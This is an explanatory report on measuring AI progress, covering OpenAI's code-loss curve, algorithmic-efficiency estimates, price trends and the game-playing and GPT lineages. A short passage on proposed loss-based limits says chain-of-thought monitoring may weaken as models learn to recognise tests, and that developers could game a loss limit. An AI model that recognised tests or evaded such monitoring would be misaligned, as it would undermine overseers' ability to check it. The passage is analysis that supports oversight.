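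Ho and colleagues showed with simulated histories that two-line fits can easily suggest accelerations that are not there, but they were looking for a doubling of the pace, and a sevenfold change is much harder to attribute to noise. The earlier rate is a strange baseline, though. At 0.022 a year, the total change from 2022 to early 2026 is between 0.07 and 0.09, about the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. OpenAI made that step within four months, going by the release dates of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The first line therefore averages an early drop with a long period of little change, and the factor of seven mainly compares 2026 with that period.

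### Why the unknown floor matters

The floor for OpenAI's code, meaning the lowest loss a model could reach on it, is unknown. Pachocki expects progress to seem slower as models approach the floor, while each small reduction in loss will correspond to a larger increase in intelligence. The table shows how much of the reducible loss each step removes for two possible floors. The last row uses a loss of 0.68, the bottom of the 0.68 to 0.70 range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities.

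| Step | Fall in loss | Reducible loss removed if the floor is 0.50 | If the floor is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 0.08 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 0.15 | 37% | 58% |
| 0.76 to 0.68 | 0.08 | 31% | 73% |

For example, if the floor is 0.50, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 includes 0.41 that can be reduced, and a fall of 0.15 removes 37% of that. If the floor is 0.65, only 0.26 can be reduced, and the same fall removes 58%. The first and last steps in the table are the same size on OpenAI's chart, but the last removes a larger share of the reducible loss than the first, about twice as large with the lower floor and three times as large with the higher one. If the floor were above 0.70, no model could reach the range.

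The difference is even larger in computing power. Assuming an α of 0.15 and unchanged methods, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 21 times as much computing power with a floor of 0.50 and about 310 times as much with a floor of 0.65. A fall of 0.15 is therefore a poor measure of an achievement without an estimate of the floor. Neither figure is an estimate of what OpenAI used, since its methods did change and α may be different for its models.

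The unknown floor makes the size of the acceleration uncertain, but it cannot account for the acceleration itself. With any floor above zero, a steady fall in loss removes a growing share of the remaining reducible loss, the part above the floor. Measured as a share of reducible loss, the 2026 rate of improvement at a loss of 0.76 was about 11 times the earlier rate at 0.91 if the floor is 0.50, and about 17 times if it is 0.65.

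### The plateau from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Because the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly, thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a larger base model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to roughly six hours for GPT-5.2. If thezvi is right, loss alone would have shown almost none of that gain, a limitation Pachocki acknowledges. Raschka is fascinated by how well loss still tracks perceived real-world performance, but the two match more closely across the series as a whole than over these three years.

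Pretraining research may have advanced despite the plateau. A newer base model could match GPT-4's loss with much less computing power, leaving more for reinforcement learning and long answers. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show such savings.

Part of the plateau could also come from a change in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 at predicting the whole text would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total error would be spread over fewer tokens. A later base model that scored 0.91 would then be better than GPT-4, but the chart would show no improvement. This could make progress before 2026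 look slower than it was, but it could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

In the account by Ge and colleagues, progress in base models was already slowing when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and it continued to level off afterward. The series supports the first claim, but OpenAI's 2026 results contradict the second. The timing also differs from that of the ECI. The ECI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, during the plateau in loss, and then held steady until the summer of 2026, months after loss had begun to fall quickly. The sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not mean that capability improved seven times as fast.

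### Explanations for the 2026 fall

Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. He adds that AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

A forum post by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more detailed version of the same explanation. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a base model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left enough time for another training run, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power it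 had accumulated in the meantime.

gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises the METR analysis for leaving it out. It deserves that status, because it fits both the plateau and the drop and doesn't require a new cause. It also agrees with Pachocki, although he has an interest in how outsiders view his company's use of automation.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. At the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, a laboratory at 0.76 would reach the range from 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months. But if the fall came from clearing a backlog, a fairer guide is the average since GPT-4, which is 0.15 over roughly three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year. At that rate, reaching the same range would take one and a half to two years. The next few base models should help show which explanation is right, because the decline would slow once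 a backlog had cleared.

Pachocki is concerned that AI systems might take over the search for better pretraining methods. Deep learning has a long history of simple ideas that people overlooked for years, and he thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. He argues by analogy with the sudden progress in mathematics, but admits that deep learning research relies more on experiments. Experiments take time and computing power, so the analogy may not fully hold.

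### Doubts about the test text

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, noting that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard or easy passage affects them all and largely cancels out of the comparison.

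A bigger problem is that the text is all code from one company. A developer that puts more code into pretraining will probably lower its model's loss on code, even if the model gets no better at history or medicine. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. Pachocki acknowledges this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their predictions of code a poor proxy for general ability, and suggests using general text to compare them with modern models. Results on general text would also be the most direct test of Ord's worry. If loss on general text also fell sharply in 2026, a change in the training mix would be a much less likely explanation.

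Even on suitable text, an average over tokens reveals little about which skills improved. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether a program works. A model that raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50% lowers its average loss by 0.039. Another model could get the same reduction by multiplying the probability of each of the other 99 tokens by 1.04, and most of those may be brackets and familiar names. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, but he values it because he expects a lower loss to bring entirely new abilities.

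### Comparing laboratories

Microsoft was the first company to follow OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and measured a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the statement thezvi quotes, he called the numbers directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer.

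At OpenAI's 2026 pace, the gap between 0.819 and 0.76 equals about four and a half months of progress. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported that Microsoft had pretrained the model on 16,000 Nvidia processors over 38 days, and that post-training was still under way in October. The model therefore matched GPT-5.6 Sol in prediction before it was a finished assistant, so the match is weak evidence of how the two would compare in use.

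Few other companies could repeat this comparison. Microsoft is an OpenAI shareholder with a licence to its technology, and Suleyman described its access to the test text as a special case. The text is also useful partly because other companies have never seen it, and some of it could end up in training data if OpenAI distributed it widely.

To compare models from companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the total error by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte file equally well, each with a total error of 240. The first tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens, for a loss of 0.80 per token, and the second splits it into 240 tokens, for a loss of 1.00. In bits, each model's total error is 240/ln 2, or about 346, which is 0.29 bits per byte. Bits per byte removes the difference between tokenizers,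 but a company whose training data resembles the test still has an advantage.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Each company's curve can show whether its own pretraining is speeding up, but determining which company is ahead would require a common test. thezvi, who reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had asked for this kind of disclosure, considers the relative path within one model family the most important thing to see at first.

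### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems has reached a specific milestone. He argues that ordinary benchmarks are useful for only a few generations, whereas loss has stayed informative from GPT-2 to the present. Loss also measures the base model directly, whether people or AI systems designed the model.

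One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as loss falls towards 0.70, partly because models will get better at recognising tests. He doubts that safety research can keep up if AI systems greatly accelerate pretraining. According to PYMNTS, he did not propose a first limit or a date.

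A limit on loss has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it also covers gains from better methods. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, and thezvi quotes him. But a limit on loss doesn't cover gains from post-training. An industry agreement in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5, but according to thezvi it would hardly have hindered the improvements that led to GPT-5.2.

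A limit would also change companies' incentives. Today a developer wants its loss to be as low as possible, but a developer close to the limit would benefit from a higher measured loss. It could, for instance, leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it in a later stage. Auditors would need to examine the whole training process to notice this.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. He points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and argues that a complete system of limits would have to compensate for the measure's weaknesses. Pachocki's proposal could do this because it combines perplexity with other measurements, but the companies would still have to agree on which ones to use.

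## Separating gains from more computing power and gains from better methods

A laboratory can lower its next model's loss by using more computing power or by finding methods and data that achieve more with the same amount, which is why Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training compute. The same ambiguity affects every measure of capability. More computing power requires chips, electricity and money, whereas competitors can often copy a good method cheaply.

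### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a quantity they call effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability than they did at a reference date. If they need only a third as much, efficiency has tripled. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because the measure also includes gains from better training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress".

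If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Two generations released 18 months apart then differ in effective compute by a factor of 15^1.5, or about 58, with compute contributing a factor of 11.2 and efficiency 5.2. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and the generations differ by a factor of 164. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in the first case and 47% in the second.

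Training compute can be counted, although outsiders often have to estimate it. Efficiency is much harder to measure, because it depends on how much compute a developer would have needed without the new methods.

### Fitting a trend to published models

Early measurements came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They warned that this may strongly understate progress, because researchers can calculate the ratio only for tasks that older methods could already do. Matching a new ability with old methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute.

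For language models, the usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They fitted a scaling law to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, with an efficiency term that grew exponentially over time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year and a 22,000-fold gain over the period. A later recalculation gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times for the annual gain.

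The fit treats all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the best methods also do the largest training runs, part of their advantage is counted as an effect of size, and the fit underestimates the gain from methods. It overestimates that gain if laboratories with weak methods compensate with larger runs. Parker Whitfill has argued that this bias could be large, and Epoch AI concedes that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper's estimate.

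### Inferring efficiency from capability scores

The *Rosetta Stone* paper, on which the ECI is based, uses capability scores in place of loss. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score *S* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The constant *k* sets how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. The estimate of *k* comes from three series of Meta's openly available Llama models. The models in each series share the same methods and data but differ in size, so differences in score should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Given that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

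If compute also grew fivefold a year, it would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, to the 0.30 from better methods. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best scores rose, so on this estimate the two sources contributed about equally.

The estimate depends heavily on which Llama series supplies *k*.

| Series | *k* | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
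| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Each series has only four models. In the third series, extra compute seems to increase capability less, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year, and a value of 1 would mean that methods contributed nothing.

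### Catching up with an older model

Another approach tracks how the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls over time. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published such an estimate in December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The team combined capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with training compute figures from Epoch AI. For each of several score thresholds, it drew a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that threshold.

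The median line fell 16-fold a year, so the compute needed to match an older model halved about every three months. A weighted average of the lines gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. A few thresholds with extreme rates raised the average. The line for a score of 45 fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, but it covered only seven months and six models. The fall over those months was about 330-fold, and the rest comes from extrapolating to a full year.

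Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. When the MIRI team repeated the analysis without both models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew the claim that those two models drove the result. He still considers the method unreliable because its results vary so widely. He also thinks it overestimates progress, since newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly by using more compute on each answer.

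The two sides' forecasts ended up fairly close. Shah's forecast for one capability level implied a 13-fold reduction over the following year, and MIRI expected about a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Matching an old model is usually easier than surpassing the best one. Developers can train a smaller model on a strong model's answers, which is called distillation, and they know in advance that the goal is achievable. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. The catch-up rate is therefore suited to comparing a new generation's small model with an old generation's flagship. It can also help estimate how soon many other organisations will be able to build something comparable. Comparing two flagships instead requires a measure of efficiency at the frontier, meaning how much the best model would improve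 if compute stayed constant. Distillation helps much less there because there is no stronger model to learn from.

Short intervals can produce absurd rates in either kind of estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that difference implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. The fivefold difference arose because the two companies had different methods at the same time.

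Based on these and other studies, Epoch AI's newsletter gave a best guess of 10-fold efficiency gains a year in 2026, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It also gave a reason to doubt such a high rate. Gains of 10-fold a year would imply a millionfold improvement over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not very different.

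### Removing innovations one at a time

Controlled experiments can test where such a large gain might come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The researchers replaced individual modern components with older ones and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the modern components improved efficiency less than twofold, and the choice among common schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, hardly mattered.

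The gains also overlapped. The researchers' baseline was an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. If the separately measured gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

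Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

A new design's advantage over an old one can grow as training runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything in the meantime. Suppose the reducible loss falls in proportion to *F*^(−0.10) for the new design and *F*^(−0.08) for the old one, where *F* is training compute. To match a new model trained with compute *F*, the old design needs compute proportional to *F*^(0.10/0.08), or *F*^1.25. The new design's advantage, measured as the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows as *F*^0.25. If training runs become 10,000 times as large, the advantage becomes ten times as large.

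The researchers then extended their measured curves to the compute used for a typical notable model of 2023, well below that of the year's largest training runs. At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
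| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total. Much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from these two, whose benefits grew as training runs expanded. The paper uses an estimate that training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year.

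Because efficiency gains depend on scale, efficiency has no single growth rate. For example, the efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the series is always about twice as efficient as they are. Both rates are correct, so an efficiency estimate should name the older method it uses for comparison.

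The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, whereas the 2023 training runs in the calculation used about 10^22, more than 100,000 times as much. Researchers also have much more experience tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. In an appendix, the 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether scaling exponents improved over time and found the effect negligible. But its data came from models that differed in many ways, which makes such an effect hard to detect. The controlled comparison therefore deserves more weight on this point.

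The implications of scale dependence for the future are less clear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. In that case, progress from new methods would stop soon after compute stopped growing. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have favoured methods that work well at large scale because their laboratories were expanding. If compute stopped growing, researchers could instead look for methods that improve results at a fixed scale.

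The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in training methods. Participants compete to train a small language model on fixed hardware to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed test text in the shortest time. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, the record fell from 45 minutes to about three. The fixed target makes the records easy to compare, but a faster run doesn't necessarily use less compute, because a program that keeps the chips busier finishes sooner without doing fewer operations. Participants also optimise for one small model, so a record doesn't show which of their techniques would help in a much larger run.

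### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have gained more from improving training data than from changing algorithms. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while the newer Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but no benchmark tests this.

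The experiments on transformers and LSTMs could not test this argument, because loss depends on the text being predicted and is hard to compare between models trained on different data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han avoided this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They took one published training method and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of method and dataset.

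With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset improved efficiency 12-fold over the oldest, and the newest training method improved it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As with the transformer components, combining the separate gains would have overstated the total.

This is good evidence that data mattered more than methods for small models on easy questions. Large models can tolerate more low-quality text, so careful filtering may help them less. They may also gain more from methods that keep big training runs stable, and those gains would barely show up in a small experiment. The datasets were mostly different selections from the same web pages, so the experiment provides little evidence about synthetic data or data that companies buy from experts.

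### The price of a fixed capability

Customers care about what it costs to use a model, so a second measure of progress is the price in dollars of reaching a fixed score. This differs from training efficiency, which matters to developers, even when the rates look similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that several well-known estimates cluster around three or four times a year, although some concern training and another concerns the cost of running a model.

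The simplest comparison uses the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that this price fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. But reasoning models generate many more tokens. If a new model's price per token is a tenth of the old model's and it uses five times as many tokens, an answer still costs half as much.

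*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same MIT group, avoids this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7 a year on a mock version of the AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7 a year, but its 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall.

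Cheaper chips and stronger competition also lower prices. To limit the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. The price of reaching a fixed score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold a year from better methods.

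The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best model of the day rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, part of the apparent progress came from this extra spending. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year overall but only by 0.68 at constant cost, so a customer with a fixed budget saw about half the overall improvement. Holding cost constant made less difference on the mock AIME, where it reduced the yearly gain from 2.6 to 2.2.

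Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to models taking on longer tasks. On tasks of the length that leading models complete half the time, the models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen. That explanation fits METR's tasks, but it does not explain the rising cost of answering GPQA-Diamond, because its questions have stayed the same.

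More recent price estimates disagree widely. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the lowest price for a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied list prices across the whole market and found that the price per token at constant capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms) between January 2025 and July 2026. All of that decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and the capability-adjusted price did not fall in the last seven months of the period.

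These results are compatible, because a typical price can fall slowly while the cheapest option improves fast. Zhu's data cannot show whether the price per completed task fell. The revised paper withdraws an earlier result on this, and all the new intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and the data included just 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate.

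Zhu also shows how much a rate can depend on how far apart a capability scale places models. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three statistical treatments, the yearly fall in log price shrank by 0.40 to 0.51, around half or more of its original size. Efficiency estimates based on capability scores have the same weakness because they also depend on the distances between models.

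### Comparing generations with different training budgets

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so more training compute cannot explain why GPT-5 is better. On the scale of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With a *k* of 0.168, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed *e*^(0.56/0.168), or about 28, times as much compute to match GPT-5. The values of *k* from the separate Llama series give factors between 16 and 106. GPT-5's advantage in efficiency was larger than these factors because it also used less compute than GPT-4.5.

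Most of this advantage probably came from post-training. GPT-4.5's base model was an exception to the plateau in loss that lasted until GPT-5.2, so OpenAI had not become 28 times as efficient at prediction alone. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models performed as well on some science and mathematics tests as conventional models with about ten times the pretraining compute. But reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which a ratio of training compute doesn't include.

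If a developer distils a new model from an older one, the usual count of the new model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the older one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. In such a case, the new model's apparent gain in efficiency depends on the older model's more compute-intensive training.

Estimates are also least reliable for post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin, and says that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. Estimates based mainly on pretraining would miss that improvement.

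Separating gains from compute and methods matters most for predicting when the next large step will come. Effective compute increases a hundredfold in about 20 months if it grows 15-fold a year, and in 16 months if it grows 30-fold. If training compute stopped growing, the same increase would take 50 months with efficiency improving threefold a year, or 31 months with efficiency improving sixfold. The increase would take longer if part of the efficiency gain depends on ever-larger training runs.

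## How techniques pass from one generation to the next

Efficiency estimates give the total gain from better methods but don't identify the methods. Researchers identify them from the laboratories' own papers and launch reports, which describe what developers kept from an earlier system, what they dropped and what they added. A few of these papers also include experiments that change one thing at a time to measure the effect of each change.

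### From AlphaGo to MuZero

One well-documented example is the series of game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019. The first, AlphaGo, learned from records of Go games between strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. One neural network suggested moves, another estimated which side was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. In March 2016, a version now called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

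AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started from random play and used no human games. DeepMind kept the search and the self-play, merged the two networks into one, and switched to a residual design, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. A larger version that trained for 40 days has the highest rating in the table. The table's figures come from DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

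| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

Elo ratings place players on a scale based on their match results. A player who is *d* points ahead is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which implies an expected score of 87%, and it won 89 of their 100 games. Like the ECI, Elo is a log-odds scale with an arbitrary zero, so a gap of 100 points means the same odds anywhere on the scale.

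AlphaGo Master helps separate the effects of the changes between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. It used AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method but, like AlphaGo Lee, started from human games and handcrafted descriptions of each position. Its rating was 1,119 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's. Learning without human knowledge, the change that made AlphaGo Zero famous, therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the rise from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero, unless differences in training time distort the comparison. DeepMind also compared several networks trained on the same set of games. The residual design and the merging of the policy and value networks each added about 600 points.

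*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero without the parts that worked only for Go. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, so AlphaGo Zero trained on eight versions of each one. AlphaZero did not, because chess pawns move only forward. It also predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. AlphaGo Zero generated its practice games with its best version so far, which a new version could replace only by winning 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero used the latest version. Apart from the amount of random exploration, its settings were the same for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

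For each of chess, shogi and Go, AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, equivalent to more than two years on a single chip. In 100-game matches, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, and it beat the shogi program Elmo 90 to 8 with two draws. Against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, it won 60 games and lost 40, a lead of only about 70 Elo points. Judged by strength at Go alone, AlphaZero would seem a minor step, although it made the method general.

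Only the method carried over between games. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero's search used a perfect simulator of the game's rules to work out the position after each possible move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searched with a model of the game that it had learned itself, although DeepMind still told it which moves were legal in the current position. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 third-generation TPUs for self-play and 16 for updating the network. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games, for which a usable simulator would have been hard to write by hand.

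Several techniques from game-playing programs reappear in language models. AlphaZero trained its network to imitate the results of its own search, so the next search started from a better network. Developers of language models similarly let a model attempt a problem many times and train it on the successful attempts. Game-playing programs also gained from computation during play. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program. Reasoning models also do better when they work longer on an answer, though they usually write one continuous line of reasoning rather than search a tree of alternatives. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search for its R1 model but reported that it was unsuccessful, because text has far more possible continuations than a chess position.

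### The GPT series

OpenAI's early GPT models changed more in size than in design. OpenAI trained each one to predict the next token, using more text each time. GPT-3, from 2020, used nearly the same network as GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters, or adjustable settings, compared with 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 did poorly.

The next addition was training from human feedback. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers written by people. They then had people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred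 answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

Training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT possible, made OpenAI's models far more useful without adding much knowledge, so a test of knowledge would have missed the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after this training on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, and the average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%.

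Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that an internal OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. That was in mid-2023. OpenAI released its first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, about fifteen months later, in September 2024. The jump in capability scores that outsiders saw in 2024 therefore came partly from a discovery made the year before.

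OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to answer. For o3, OpenAI used roughly ten times as much computation for both, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use tools such as web search.

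GPT-5 combined these lines in one product, though not yet in one network. OpenAI described it as a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, a reasoning model that succeeded o3, and a router that chose between them for each request. GPT-6 Astra also combines the two lines and offers a choice of effort settings. OpenAI did not publish enough about any of these models to show how much of each one's gain over its predecessor came from a better base model and how much from reinforcement learning.

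### DeepSeek's comparison on a fixed base model

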